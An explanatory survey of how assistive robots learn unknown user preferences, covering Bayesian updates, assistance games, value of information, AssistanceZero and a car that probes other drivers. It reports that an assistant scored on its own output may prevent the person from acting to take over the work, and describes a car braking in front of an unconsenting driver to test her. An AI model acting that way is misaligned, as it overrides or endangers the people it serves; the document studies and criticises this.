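# How Assistive Robots Act to Learn Their Users' Unknown Preferences

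## Preferences, beliefs and the ways a robot can find out

An assistive robot helps a person with daily life. *Physically Assistive Robots* (Nanavati, Ranganeni and Cakmak, 2023) distinguishes two kinds by how they interact with people. A physically assistive robot helps through physical interaction, such as feeding or dressing someone, fetching things, or steadying someone who is walking. A socially assistive robot helps through social interaction, such as supporting therapy for autistic children, keeping older people company or encouraging a user to exercise. Both kinds have to suit the preferences of the person they serve. A preference is what that person wants done, or how they want it done, and the robot seldom knows it at the start.

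A robot bringing a drink to a woman who uses a wheelchair can approach quickly or slowly, stop close to her chair or farther away, and put the glass in her hand or on the table beside her. She will like some of these deliveries and dislike others, but the robot has no record of which. *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback* (2021) reports a laboratory study of a similar task, in which participants trained a Fetch, a wheeled robot with one arm, to serve a drink as they preferred. They had five features to consider: which drink was served, how a pan in front of the robot was turned, whether the drink passed over the pan or behind it, how high the arm rose and how fast it moved.

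### What people want, and why a default will not do

Canal, Alenyà and Torras, in *A Taxonomy of Preferences for Physically Assistive Robots*, sort preferences by their role in the robot's program. Decision-making preferences determine which action the robot takes when several would reach the goal, and configuration preferences determine how it carries out that action. In the drink example, whether the robot puts the drink in the user's hand or on the table is a decision-making preference, while speed and distance are configuration preferences.

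The decision-making branch covers communication and context. Users differ in whether they want the robot to announce every step or only the important ones, whether they want it to ask about missing information or work it out itself, and whether they mind being asked to shift in their seat. Context includes the user's body, mind and tastes, as well as the time of day, the room and the company. The configuration branch covers distance, timing, speed, force and the robot's manner, which Canal and colleagues describe using the five personality traits that psychologists use.

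Their worked example is Aunt Mery, an invented 80-year-old woman with back pain and a healing fracture in her right arm. While the robot fits her shoe, she can hold her foot up for thirty seconds if she is alone, or for a minute if a relative is helping. When it puts on her coat, she wants normal force, but less on the injured arm. She likes medium speed in general and slow feeding in the morning. Medium speed is a global preference, which holds across tasks, but her specific preference for slow feeding overrides it. In the taxonomy, "in the morning" is a modifier, which only limits when another preference applies.

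Canal and colleagues also count impairments as preferences, so a user who cannot move her right arm "prefers" not to use it. This simplifies the program, but a robot that learns must distinguish impairments from tastes, because it may reasonably test a taste by trying the alternative but should not test an impairment that way. They exclude safety, arguing that a robot that touches people must be safe as delivered and that users should not be able to change the safety level.

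A manufacturer could still ship the robot with settings that suit most people, but it would need to know what those settings are. In *How May I Serve You?*, Dautenhahn, Walters and colleagues had a robot bring a TV remote control to seated people from the front, the left and the right. They expected people to prefer the frontal approach, because a robot in full view ought to feel safest. In the pooled results of their two trials, 59% of participants preferred the right, 28% the left and 13% the front. A robot set to approach from the front would have used the direction that 80% liked least, and one set to approach from the right would still not have matched the first choice of 41%.

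Those participants were convention delegates, students and university staff. In the second trial, 40% of them found the robot too slow and nobody found it too fast, so a designer working from their answers would have sped it up. A user with a spinal cord injury may need a slower robot. *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning* (Shankar, Ding and Gao, 2026) gives the example of someone who wants a slower approach to feel secure and a larger distance to protect the wheelchair.

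The closest real study to the drink example also found no single preference that a robot could use as a default. In *Hand It Over or Set It Down*, Choi, Chen and colleagues tested a robot with eight patients from a clinic for amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that gradually takes away the ability to move. Each patient received eighteen deliveries of a phone, a medicine bottle or a remote control, half into the hand and half onto a table. Four patients felt more comfortable with delivery to the hand and four with delivery to the table. Those who preferred the table said it let them choose when and how to take hold, and several slid an arm along its surface to reach the object. Those who preferred the hand said they had less far to reach. Delivery to the hand took about half as long (135 seconds against 264), but nobody gave speed as a reason for preferring it. Delivery to the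 table succeeded more often (97% against 78%). Choosing one method for its speed or its success rate would therefore have given half the patients the one they found less comfortable.

One man in that study preferred the table because direct delivery had failed with him nine times. His preference was partly a judgement of the robot's competence, and might have changed if the robot had been repaired. Preferences also depend on the situation. In *Hand Over or Place On The Table?* (2025), fifteen people played a typing game while a robot brought them objects, and with their hands busy they had a better experience when it placed the objects on the table. For feeding, Nanavati and colleagues' review of 87 papers reports that the bite size, timing and speed people want depend on their impairment, their tastes and whether they are eating with others.

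### A reward, a belief and one comparison

To act on a preference, a robot needs it in a form it can compute with. The usual form is a reward function, a rule that scores robot behaviour by how well it suits the user. Dennler, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Improving through Interaction*, write it as a weighted sum of features, where a feature is a number that describes the behaviour. For the drink:

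R = w₁ × speed + w₂ × distance + w₃ × table

Here "table" is 1 if the robot uses the table and 0 if it uses her hand. The features are the same for every user, but each user has her own weights, which the robot has to estimate. A positive w₁ means she likes it fast, a negative w₁ means she likes it slow, and the size of w₁ shows how much she cares about speed.

A weighted sum can't represent some preferences unless its features are chosen carefully. If distance enters only as a number of centimetres, the highest score always lies at one extreme, as near or as far away as possible, whereas most people want something in between. Bıyık (2022) met this problem in *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* when people taught a robot a form of mini-golf. With a linear reward, the best-scoring shot always lay near the edge of the robot's range. A preference can also depend on a combination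 of features. Shankar and colleagues imagine a user who prefers fast to slow and silent to talkative but strongly dislikes a robot that is both fast and silent, because it startles her. Dennler and colleagues defend the linear form on the ground that features can be as complicated as one likes. Adding the square of the distance does let the score peak in the middle, and a separate feature can stand for "fast and silent", but somebody has to think of these features first.

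The robot does not know the user's weights, so it keeps a belief, which is a probability for each set of weights she might have. It updates the belief by Bayes' rule after each piece of evidence. It multiplies the old probability of each set of weights by the probability that the user would have acted as she did if those were her weights, then rescales the results so that they sum to one.

That calculation requires a model of how people choose. The standard assumption is noisily rational choice: people usually pick the option they prefer, and err more often when the options are close in value. For two behaviours A and B,

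P(she picks A) = exp(β R(A)) / [exp(β R(A)) + exp(β R(B))]

β measures how reliably she follows her preference. When it is zero she chooses at random, and when it is large she almost never errs. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, derive the formula by supposing that a person settles, on average, for something close to the best option, while assuming as little else about her as possible.

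Now suppose the robot considers only two hypotheses, that she likes a slow approach (w₁ = −1) or that she likes a fast one (w₁ = +1). Speed is 0 for slow and 1 for fast, and β is 1. Earlier users mostly liked a brisk robot, so it starts with a probability of 0.6 that she likes a fast approach. It shows her a slow approach and a fast one, otherwise identical, and she picks the slow one. If she likes a slow approach, the slow one scores 0 and the fast one −1, so the chance that she picks slow is 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or 0.73. If she likes a fast approach, the scores are 0 and +1, and the chance is 1/(1 + e), or 0.27.

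| Hypothesis | Belief before | Chance that she picks slow | Product | Belief after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She likes it slow | 0.40 | 0.73 | 0.292 | 0.64 |
| She likes it fast | 0.60 | 0.27 | 0.161 | 0.36 |

The last column is each product divided by their sum, 0.454. After one answer, the robot favors slow over fast but is still uncertain. A second identical answer would raise the belief in slow to 0.83, and a third to 0.93. This arithmetic treats the answers as independent of each other once the weights are fixed. Bıyık makes this assumption, as do Dennler and colleagues. It is optimistic, since someone who misunderstood the first question will probably misunderstand the second.

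The robot's belief also depends a good deal on β. If the robot had assumed a β of 3, her single answer would have moved the belief to 0.93. A user with a tremor may touch the wrong picture on a screen, and a robot that overestimates her reliability will treat the mistake as a strong preference.

### Watching, asking, probing and trying

In passive learning, the robot observes what people do anyway or accepts whatever demonstrations they offer. *PARAssist* (2026) describes a robot that learned the order in which people like to do things by watching them do their share of a joint task, such as making pizza. Jeon and colleagues stress how much people "leak" about their preferences in this way. A push against the robot's arm is evidence about more than that one movement, and a neat row of shoes by the door is evidence that somebody cares about keeping them tidy.

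Their method treats every such act as a choice, and the programmer has to work out what else the person could have done. If the woman switches the robot off as it rolls towards her with the glass, her alternative was to do nothing. Even if she doesn't know she is teaching it, the robot compares stopping on the spot with carrying on, infers that carrying on was worse, and updates its belief with the formula above.

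But a robot that only watches cannot investigate the weights it is unsure about, a limit Bıyık notes for demonstrations. This leaves a wide gap in assistive work. The woman has the robot because she does not fetch her own drink, so she cannot show it how she would.

The alternative is information-seeking action, which is anything the robot says or does partly to learn what the user wants. Slowing down because the carpet is thick doesn't count, even if the robot happens to learn something from the user's face. Designers choose information-seeking actions by their information gain or their value of information. Information gain is how much they expect an answer to reduce the robot's uncertainty. Value of information is how much better they expect the robot to serve the user with the answer than without it.

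The simplest method is to ask in words, such as "Shall I put it on the table?" The user knows that the robot is asking, and roughly what it will do with her reply. She may also care how personal the questions are. Participants in *Robot-Assisted Social Dining as a White Glove Service* (2026) wanted a robot that learned their needs, and one proposed a "teaching mode" in which users would show it what they like, but another said that it "shouldn't know...our disabilities". Asking why she wants the robot to go slowly could therefore be too intrusive, although asking how fast it should go would not be.

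The robot can also ask without words, by showing the user options. It performs two or more deliveries, or plays videos of them, and she picks one or ranks them. As with a question in words, she knows that the robot is asking for an answer, but she is less likely to know why it chose those deliveries or what it will infer about deliveries it has not shown her.

A robot can use a probing movement to learn a user's preference without visibly asking a question. It moves closer to the user than it needs to, pauses, and registers whether she leans back or reaches for the glass. The robot treats her reaction as an answer, but she may take the pause for ordinary hesitation and has no reason to think she is being asked something unless someone has told her.

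Lastly, the robot can try a complete delivery and watch how it goes, fast today and slow tomorrow. This is called exploration, and it is hard to avoid during the cold start, when a robot must act for a new user it knows nothing about. The user sees a good or bad delivery and usually cannot tell that it was a test unless she is told. Dautenhahn and colleagues told their participants that the robot was new to the household and had to find out which direction they preferred, and then tried all three directions.

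### Users who tire, cannot object or cannot do without the robot

All of these methods impose an elicitation burden, which is the time, effort and fatigue involved in telling a robot what one wants. The users of assistive robots are often the people least able to bear it. A healthy volunteer can sit through dozens of comparisons, but Shankar and colleagues write that judging dozens of robot settings causes severe physical fatigue and cognitive overload in people with profound motor impairments.

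Probing and trying require less effort from the user but carry more risk. A person who can walk can step back from a robot that comes too close. The woman in the wheelchair may be unable to, and if she speaks slowly, the robot may have finished before she can protest. A failure in feeding, as Nanavati and colleagues point out, can cause choking or cuts, and one in walking assistance can cause a collision or a fall. The users in the studies they reviewed wanted to be able to stop the robot at any moment.

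A user's inability to object also corrupts what the robot learns. In the worked example, the belief in slow is 0.64 after her one answer. The robot then makes a fast delivery, and she does not press the stop button. If a stopped robot scores 0, the choice formula puts the chance of her letting it continue at 0.27 if she likes it slow and 0.73 if she likes it fast. The belief in slow drops back to 0.40, its value before her answer. But if she cannot reach the button, letting the robot continue was her only option, and the belief should have stayed at 0.64. Jeon and colleagues warn more generally that the robot never observes the options a person had in mind, and that a wrong guess about them can lead it to the wrong reward.

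Dependence on a robot also makes a user's acceptance weak evidence of her preferences. An owner who dislikes how a robot vacuum cleaner behaves can switch it off and sweep the floor, but a thirsty person who relies on a robot for her drink will take the glass even if she dislikes how the robot delivers it.

There is little evidence on such users. Choi and colleagues observe that people with motor impairments can be more vulnerable to a robot's errors, but their study excluded patients with severe arm impairments, who could not have grasped the objects. Half of the 87 papers Nanavati and colleagues reviewed involved no participants with disabilities, and some researchers had volunteers wear blindfolds or braces instead.

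## The assistance game, in which a robot serves a goal it does not know

A robot with a belief about its user's preferences must still choose between acting on its best guess and using some of the user's effort to improve that guess. The assistance game formally models this choice. A person and a robot share one reward function, but only the person knows it. The robot scores well only if the person gets what she wants, so it has a reason to find out what that is.

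### A helper that watches

The model grew out of *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance*, in which Fern, Natarajan and colleagues sought one framework for many kinds of assistant, from office software to help for people with dementia. They built partly on COACH, a system that prompts people with dementia through daily activities. COACH's designers had treated prompting as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a model of acting step by step when part of the situation is hidden. In COACH, the person's goal is fixed and the state of the task is hidden. Fern and colleagues instead assumed that the assistant sees the state of the world and everything the person does, but not her goal.

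In their assistant POMDP, each state is a pair (w, g), where w is the visible state of the world and g is the person's hidden goal. At each turn the assistant either acts or does nothing, and when it does nothing the person takes a step. A policy π(a | w, g) gives the probability that she takes action a in state w if her goal is g. Every step carries a penalty, and the assistant tries to minimize the expected total. After it sees her take action a, it updates its belief about g by Bayes' rule, using π for the probability of a under each goal. Fern and colleagues began with the noisily rational formula for π, assuming that people are fairly good at pursuing their goals, and adjusted it as the assistant saw more of the person's actions.

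Solving such a POMDP exactly is infeasible for all but the simplest tasks, so Fern and colleagues used a shortcut. The assistant scores each action under every possible goal, weights each score by how likely it believes that goal to be, and assumes that it will know the goal from the next step on. An assistant that follows this rule never acts in order to learn. Fern and colleagues thought this would seldom matter, because people soon reveal their goal by what they do.

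They tested the shortcut with twelve people in two computer games. In the first, the player crossed a grid of rooms to fetch something while the assistant opened doors. Players did a little under half the work of the best unaided route, whereas an assistant that knew the goal would have cut the work to 22% of that route. In the second, a cooking game, players did about 60% of the unaided work. The assistant often waited in this game because the player had to put back any wrong ingredient it fetched. The researchers assigned the goals because people in earlier informal trials had changed their minds halfway through.

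The players in the grid game were computer science graduate students, and every move they made gave evidence of their goals. The woman waiting for her drink makes few moves, so she gives the robot less evidence. In a longer article with the same title, Fern, Natarajan and colleagues (2014) proved that finding the best assistant policy is PSPACE-complete, which means nobody knows an efficient general method for it. Their proof uses a case in which the person's actions reveal almost nothing about her goal until it is too late to help. They call such cases pathological and unlike realistic assistance, but helping a user who can barely move comes close to such a case.

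### Two players with one reward

Fern and colleagues treated the person as part of the environment, unaware of the assistant. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) treats the person as a second player. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from someone's behaviour, assuming that she is simply doing the task well. In the paper's example, making coffee efficiently while a robot watches is a poor way to teach the robot. It would learn more if the person explained the steps and showed it where the spare coffee is.

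Their game has these parts, filled in here for a robot that can put a glass on the left or the right of the woman's tray:

| Part | Meaning | In the drink example |
|---|---|---|
| S | States of the world | Where the robot, the glass and the tray are |
| Aᴴ, Aᴿ | Actions open to the human and the robot | She can speak or point; it can drive, ask or put the glass down |
| T | Chance of each next state, given both actions | How likely the glass is to end up where the robot aimed |
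| Θ | Possible reward parameters θ, which only the human sees | "Left" or "right" |
| R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ) | The reward that both players receive | 10 for the side she wants, 2 for the other |
| P₀ | Starting probabilities, which both players know | 0.7 for left, 0.3 for right |
| γ | Discount on later rewards | How much less a late drink is worth |

At the start, the human learns θ and the robot does not. At every step, both see the state, choose actions, see each other's choices and receive the same reward. Because they share the reward, the human has an incentive to teach and the robot to learn.

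Teaching a robot can mean doing a task less well than one could. In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a person makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, and then a robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose that a paperclip is worth 0.54 to her and a staple 0.46. Working alone, she would make two paperclips, worth 1.08. A robot that assumed she was simply making what she valued most would conclude that she favours paperclips and make 90, worth 48.6. If she makes one of each instead, she gives up 0.08, but a robot that interprets her choice as teaching infers that she is nearly indifferent and makes 50 of each, worth 50.

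### From a game to a POMDP

A game with two players is normally much harder to solve than a problem with one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues showed that their assistance game reduces to a POMDP for an imaginary coordinator who instructs both players in advance. The coordinator doesn't know θ either, so it gives the human a rule that covers every possible θ, such as "point left if you want left, point right if you want right". The hidden state is the pair (s, θ), and the robot needs only its current belief about θ from the history. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) explains that each action in this POMDP combines a robot action with a complete rule for the human. With three human actions and ten possible preferences, there are 3¹⁰, or 59,049, such rules.

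The result is the best that a user and robot could do if they agreed on everything beforehand, but a user with a new robot has made no such agreements.

The more practical route is to fix a model of how she behaves, πᴴ(aᴴ | s, θ), and let the robot plan around it. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, credit the proof that this also gives a POMDP to Shah, Freire and colleagues (2020), in *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning*. The hidden state is still (s, θ), but the only actions left to choose are the robot's. When the robot acts, the model supplies the probability of each thing she might do, and T supplies the next state:

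P(s′ | s, θ, aᴿ) = Σ πᴴ(aᴴ | s, θ) × T(s′ | s, aᴴ, aᴿ), summed over her possible actions aᴴ

θ stays the same throughout. The robot observes what she did and updates its belief about θ as in the assistant POMDP, with πᴴ in place of π. She has become part of the environment again, and everything now depends on πᴴ.

### What a question is worth

In this POMDP, asking a question is an action like any other. It reduces the reward, but the answer changes the robot's belief. The robot compares whole plans by their expected reward, and "ask, then put the glass where she said" sometimes scores higher than "put it on the left", so the robot can choose to ask without an added bonus for curiosity. Shah's *Extracting and Using Preference Information from the State of the World* describes learning in such a setting as instrumentally useful, meaning that the robot learns because learning helps it earn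 the reward.

With the numbers in the table above, a robot that acts at once should choose the left, which is worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 2 = 7.6 on average. If it asks and she answers reliably, it will always choose correctly and the delivery is worth 10. The value of information is the difference, 2.4, and the robot should ask if the burden on her is less than that. If the burden is 1, asking is worth 9. If she speaks with difficulty and the burden is 3, asking is worth 7, so the robot should act on its guess.

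Suppose next that the robot receives the answer she intends only 80% of the time, because her speech is hard to make out or her hand slips on a switch. The robot's belief in left rises to 0.90 after "left" and falls to 0.37 after "right", so it should still follow the answer. But it will now choose the wrong side one time in five, and the delivery is worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 2 = 8.4 on average. The value of information drops from 2.4 to 0.8.

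| What the robot does | Delivery | Cost of the question | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puts the glass on the left without asking | 7.6 | 0 | 7.6 |
| Asks; reliable answer | 10 | 1 | 9 |
| Asks; reliable answer, but speaking is hard | 10 | 3 | 7 |
| Asks; answer right 80% of the time | 8.4 | 1 | 7.4 |

Ignoring what it takes to get an answer, the answer never has negative value for a robot that interprets it correctly. If p is the probability the robot assigns to left being the correct choice, left has an expected value of 2 + 8p and right has 10 − 8p. The robot picks the higher of the two, so a graph of its expected value against p is a V with a minimum of 6 at p = 0.5. An answer may raise or lower p, but the expected new p equals the old p. Because the graph is a V, its expected height at the new p is never less than its height at the old p.

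However, the value of asking can be zero. If her answers were correct 70% of the time, an answer of "right" would lower the robot's belief in left to exactly 0.5, and the robot would gain nothing by switching sides. Her answer would still provide about 0.1 bits of information on average, so a robot rewarded for each bit might ask her even though the answer could not improve her drink.

The shortcut that Fern and colleagues used goes wrong here in another way. It assumes that the robot will know the goal after the next step, so if a moment's delay carries no penalty, waiting looks worth 10, more than asking or guessing, and the robot waits. If she does nothing that reveals the side she wants, the robot's belief is still 0.7 on the next turn, and it waits again. Fern and colleagues suggest combining the shortcut with a short search through possible future beliefs when an assistant can ask questions.

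Asking is also worth more if the robot will bring more than one drink. If her preference stays the same and the robot would learn nothing from the first delivery, a reliable answer is worth 2.4 per delivery. Over two deliveries it is worth 4.8, enough to justify a question that lowers her reward by 3.

The robot's score is the woman's own reward, so her effort in answering a question counts in full against it, but only if someone has entered the right figure for that effort. A designer who tests the robot on healthy colleagues may set the penalty at 1 when for her it is 3. The robot will then calculate that asking yields 9, and its question will leave her with 7 instead of the 7.6 she would get without it.

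### Useful work before the answer

Shah, Freire and colleagues compared robots that solve an assistance game with robots that first learn a reward function and then act on it. They tested the robots in toy kitchens, simulated on a small grid with a simulated person. In one kitchen, the robot has to make a pie but doesn't know which filling the person wants, and she is not yet available to answer. The assistance robot makes the dough, which every filling needs, and leaves the filling until it can find out what she wants. A robot that has to finish learning before it acts can't make the dough while it waits.

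In another kitchen, the robot knows that the user wants apple pie but not whether wormy apples may go in her compost. It asks only if it finds worms. A designer writing a questionnaire in advance would have to include the compost question for every user, though most would never need it.

Both behaviours save the user effort. The robot with the drink can fill the glass and carry it to the tray before it asks about left or right, so that she doesn't have to wait after she answers. It should stop where it can reach either side. *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (2022) treats the general case, in which the robot can learn nothing about the true reward until it is revealed after some delay. The best policy balances the reward the robot expects now against its ability to do well under a range of possible rewards later.

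### A building game with 10⁴⁰⁰ goals

For years researchers solved assistance games only on this small scale, with fewer than twenty possible goals. Laidlaw and colleagues used a much larger one, a building task in the video game Minecraft. A person sees a blueprint of a house on a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 positions. The assistant sees the grid and the person's actions but not the blueprint, which could show any of more than 10⁴⁰⁰ houses. Each correct placement or removal of a block earns a point, and each incorrect one loses a point.

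PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, failed because most of the assistant's blocks were wrong early in training, so it learned to build almost nothing. Rewarding the assistant only for its own blocks helped a little, but Laidlaw and colleagues warn that this is no longer an assistance game and could be dangerous, because the assistant may gain by stopping the person from acting so that it can do the work itself. An assistive robot scored on how many tasks it completes would have the same reason to take over tasks its user can do.

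The AssistanceZero algorithm separates predicting from acting. A neural network predicts, from what has happened so far, which block belongs in each position of the house and what the person will do next. A search procedure then uses these predictions to test sequences of actions before the assistant acts. Working with a simulated person, the assistant built about 26% of the house and cut the person's actions from 245 to 179. An assistant trained to imitate a human expert helper built 3% and saved about four actions.

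Sixteen people then built a house under four conditions: alone, with AssistanceZero, with the imitating assistant, and with an expert human helper. They needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. On a five-point scale, they rated its helpfulness 3.1 on average, compared with 1.7 for the imitating assistant and 4.0 for the human.

The assistant could only move, place blocks and break them. It could not ask questions, so it learned from what people built and from their corrections. When it had made the walls too high and the player broke a block or two, it removed the rest of the extra blocks. Participants liked this. Such a correction takes a click in a video game, but with a physical robot, the user would have to put up with the mistake and then be able to object to it.

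### Settling the goal in one move

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, looked for cases in which the robot can learn the goal from a single action. In their example, a person and a robot are building one of two shapes. Two blocks are already stacked, and each partner will add one more. The first shape needs both new blocks at the side, while the second needs one at the side and one on top, in either order. A correct block scores 1 and an incorrect block scores −1.

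Suppose the robot starts with a belief of 0.2 in the first shape, which is the one she wants, and she puts her block at the side. If the robot assumes she acts as if she were alone, it expects this move for certain from someone building the first shape and half the time from someone building the second. Its belief in the first shape rises to 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5), or one third. The second shape is still more likely, so the robot puts its own block on top and completes the wrong shape. If she had put hers on top, it would have put its own at the side and completed the same wrong shape. Whenever its starting belief in the first shape is below a third, nothing she can do will get her the shape she wants.

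A pragmatic robot assumes that its user chose her action partly to inform it. If she had wanted the second shape, she would have done better to put her block on top, since that could not be mistaken for the first shape. The robot therefore takes a block at the side to mean the first shape, and adds its own block beside it. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call this robot corrigible, because the user can steer it to either goal whatever it believed at the start.

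One round of such reasoning provably gives the best possible strategy if each goal has its own signalling actions, shared with no other goal, and signalling leaves the human no worse off. Under these conditions, the robot can find the strategy with an amount of computing proportional to the number of goals times the numbers of human and robot actions. When one action is the best signal for two goals, the robot learns only part of what it needs. The proof also assumes that the human reasons perfectly. The test was a calculation on the block example, without participants.

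### If the model of the person is wrong

The most serious objection to this approach is that the robot is only as good as its model of how people behave. If that model is wrong, a robot that asks the user what she wants and obeys her can serve her worse than one that ignores her. In the drink example, a robot that assumes every answer is correct will ask, which lowers its total by 1, and expect to end with 9. If she is in fact right 80% of the time, it gets 7.4, slightly less than if it had not asked. If her answers are no better than a coin toss, it gets 5.

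*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) allows for human error, but assumes that both players know the statistics of the errors. The robot cannot simply learn a person's errors and goals together from her behaviour. Rohin Shah, interviewed on the podcast AXRP (2020), described experiments in which an algorithm inferred both without any other information. It found combinations of errors and goals that reproduced the behaviour, but acting on the inferred reward earned about zero on average. A person who keeps reaching to the left may want something there, or may want something on the right and be unable to reach it, and her movements alone do not show which.

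Laidlaw and colleagues address this by learning the model from people instead of assuming it. They built eight models of a human builder, trained an assistant with each, and tested each assistant with the other seven models. The assistants trained on models of a rational or noisily rational builder did worst. Those trained on models that combined planning with imitation of recorded play did best. This is evidence against the formula that most preference learning relies on, and evidence that the problems it causes can be fixed. But the recordings came from five people, four of whom had played Minecraft before. For someone whose tremor or paralysis is unlike anyone else's, there is no such group to record, and recording her for hours adds to the burden that the robot was meant to reduce.

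Lazarski and Fernández Fisac offer a different reply, for the case in which the robot does not know whether its user is trying to teach it. Other researchers had argued that a pragmatic robot is more sensitive to this than a literal one, which assumes that she acts as if alone. Their answer is that a pragmatic robot responds more strongly to what people do, and so leaves them more control, even when its model is inaccurate. Their own example allows a check. With a starting belief of 0.2 in the first shape, and people who do want it one time in five, the average scores out of a possible 2 are:

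| | Literal robot | Pragmatic robot |
|---|---|---|
| Person acts as if alone | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| Person chooses actions to inform the robot | 1.6 | 2.0 |

The pragmatic robot does better only if more than half of its users are teaching it. With the others, it reads meaning into a block that someone put at the side for no particular reason. It gives people control if they know how it will interpret their actions, but an unfamiliar or cognitively impaired user may not know. Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, found the same weakness in a different game, where strategies that use the human's actions purely as a code can be optimal but do arbitrarily badly if the robot decodes the actions differently.

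In an interview on AXRP (2021), Hadfield-Menell also defended the assistance game on more modest grounds, as a way to study how people can get a system's behaviour right outside the laboratory, often at the first attempt. On that view, the model is useful partly because it can expose bad assumptions about people. Some researchers now deliberately test an assistant whose model of the user differs from the simulated user it serves, as in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026). Others drop the assumption that the user knows her own preferences, as in *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019).

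The person and the robot could also work out a code through practice. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies a game that the two play repeatedly, in which the person's preferences may change from round to round. It gives learning rules under which the pair's average reward approaches at least 63% of what the best fixed pair of strategies would have achieved, and proves that no efficient method can guarantee a larger share unless a widely held conjecture in complexity theory is false. The robot needs no prior model of the person, but it must see the reward after every round, and the person must follow a demanding algorithm of her own.

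Practice is also slow. Under the general guarantee, halving the remaining shortfall takes about sixteen times as many rounds, and for an assistive robot each round is a real drink or meal. If the robot and the user start with a shared code for what her actions mean, it takes about four times as many.

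## A car that nudges another driver to learn how they drive

A robot can learn more from each drink or meal it helps with if it chooses some of its movements for what they will reveal about the user. *Information Gathering Actions over Human Internal State* (Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues, 2016) gives an early and clear example from traffic, in which a simulated automated car edges into another driver's lane to see whether she makes room. The car does not serve the other driver, but Sadigh and colleagues meant the method for any robot that acts around people, and they foresaw one use close to assistance. A robot that is helping someone steer a robotic arm, but is unsure which object she wants, could commit to one and learn from her reaction whether it guessed right.

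### How the car plans a probe

The hidden state, written φ, is what the car is trying to learn about the driver. In the tests it had two values, attentive and distracted, but it could also be a driving style, a goal or a preference. The car observes the position, heading and speed of both vehicles. It keeps a belief about φ and assumes that φ does not change during the encounter.

The car needs a model of how each kind of driver would react before it can learn from a reaction. Sadigh and colleagues assume that a driver maximizes her own reward for keeping up speed, staying on the road and near the middle of her lane, and avoiding other vehicles. They estimated the weights of these features from driving recorded in a simulator. For the distracted driver, they then lowered the weight on avoiding collisions by hand instead of estimating it from distracted people.

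The car also has to predict how her driving will change if it changes its own plan slightly. Let R be her reward, u the car's control (say, its steering) and v hers. She is already doing what is best for her, so the slope of R with respect to v is zero, and it must still be zero after she has adjusted to the car's change. This condition gives the size of her adjustment:

dv/du = − (∂²R/∂v∂u) / (∂²R/∂v²)

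The numerator measures how much the car's movement changes the driver's best choice, and the denominator measures how much she loses by departing from it. Her reward depends on the automated car only through collision avoidance. If a driver gives collision avoidance little weight, the numerator is near zero and she hardly responds, while an attentive driver brakes or swerves. The car looks for movements that make the difference between these responses large.

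It scores each plan by

expected drop in uncertainty about φ + λ × driving reward

Uncertainty here is the entropy of the car's belief, which is zero when one kind of driver has probability 1 and highest when both kinds are equally likely. The driving reward covers the car's goals, including not crashing, and λ sets how much those goals count relative to learning. Sadigh and colleagues chose λ by experiment.

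At each step, the car starts with a short sequence of its own controls, predicts how each kind of driver would respond, and computes what its belief would be after seeing that response. It adjusts the sequence until the score stops improving. Then it moves, observes the driver, updates its belief with the noisily rational formula and plans again. For simplicity, the modeled driver is assumed to know the car's whole sequence in advance, which is questionable for a driver who is not looking.

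### Nudging, braking and inching forward

The researchers compared this car with a passive one, which updated its belief in the same way but planned only to avoid collisions. They used three situations:

| Situation | Passive car | Probing car | When the driver was distracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side by side on a highway | Keeps to its lane | Nudges into the driver's lane | It moved back to its own lane |
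| Driver behind on a highway | Drives straight on | Brakes in front of the driver | It braked less |
| Facing each other at an intersection | Waits | Inches forward | It stopped, and even backed up |

The optimization produced these manoeuvres without anyone programming them in. When simulated drivers behaved exactly as the model assumed, the probing car's estimate of the driver was more accurate than the passive car's in every situation. The passive car sometimes misidentified distracted drivers as attentive.

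Eight people aged 21 to 26 then drove in a two-dimensional simulator with a steering wheel and pedals. Each encountered both cars, sometimes while paying attention to the road and sometimes while playing a game on a phone. Attentive drivers kept a larger distance from a car that nudged in or braked than distracted drivers did. When the car inched into the intersection, attentive drivers slowed down and did not cross. With the passive car, attentive and distracted drivers behaved much more alike.

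The study measured the probability the car assigned to the driver being attentive. This averaged 0.66 for attentive drivers and 0.34 for distracted ones, across the probing and passive cars combined. The probing car's estimates were significantly higher than the passive car's for attentive drivers and lower for distracted ones (p < 0.0001). Sadigh and colleagues plot this advantage over time but don't give an average for each car, so the study shows the direction of the advantage more clearly than its size. The p-value is small partly because each drive supplied many readings, so it is weaker evidence about how closely other drivers would resemble these eight.

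Learning about another driver is useful only if it helps the car drive better. In the journal version of the work, *Planning for cars that coordinate with people*, Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues (2018) added an analysis of the car's own reward and found that probing improved efficiency as well as estimation. They also extended the method from estimating driving style to estimating drivers' intentions.

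### What a driver did not agree to

Unlike the partners in an assistance game, the car and the driver don't share a reward. The driver behind the car has to brake so that the car can learn about her, but the car's objective doesn't account for her annoyance or fright. She also didn't consent to take part.

The other driver may not notice that the car is testing her. The model treats her as simply driving, not trying to inform or mislead the car. A test of attention only works if she isn't warned, because a warning would make a distracted driver attentive. But a driver who doesn't know about the test can't correct a false conclusion the car draws from it, whereas someone who is asked a question can say that she didn't understand it.

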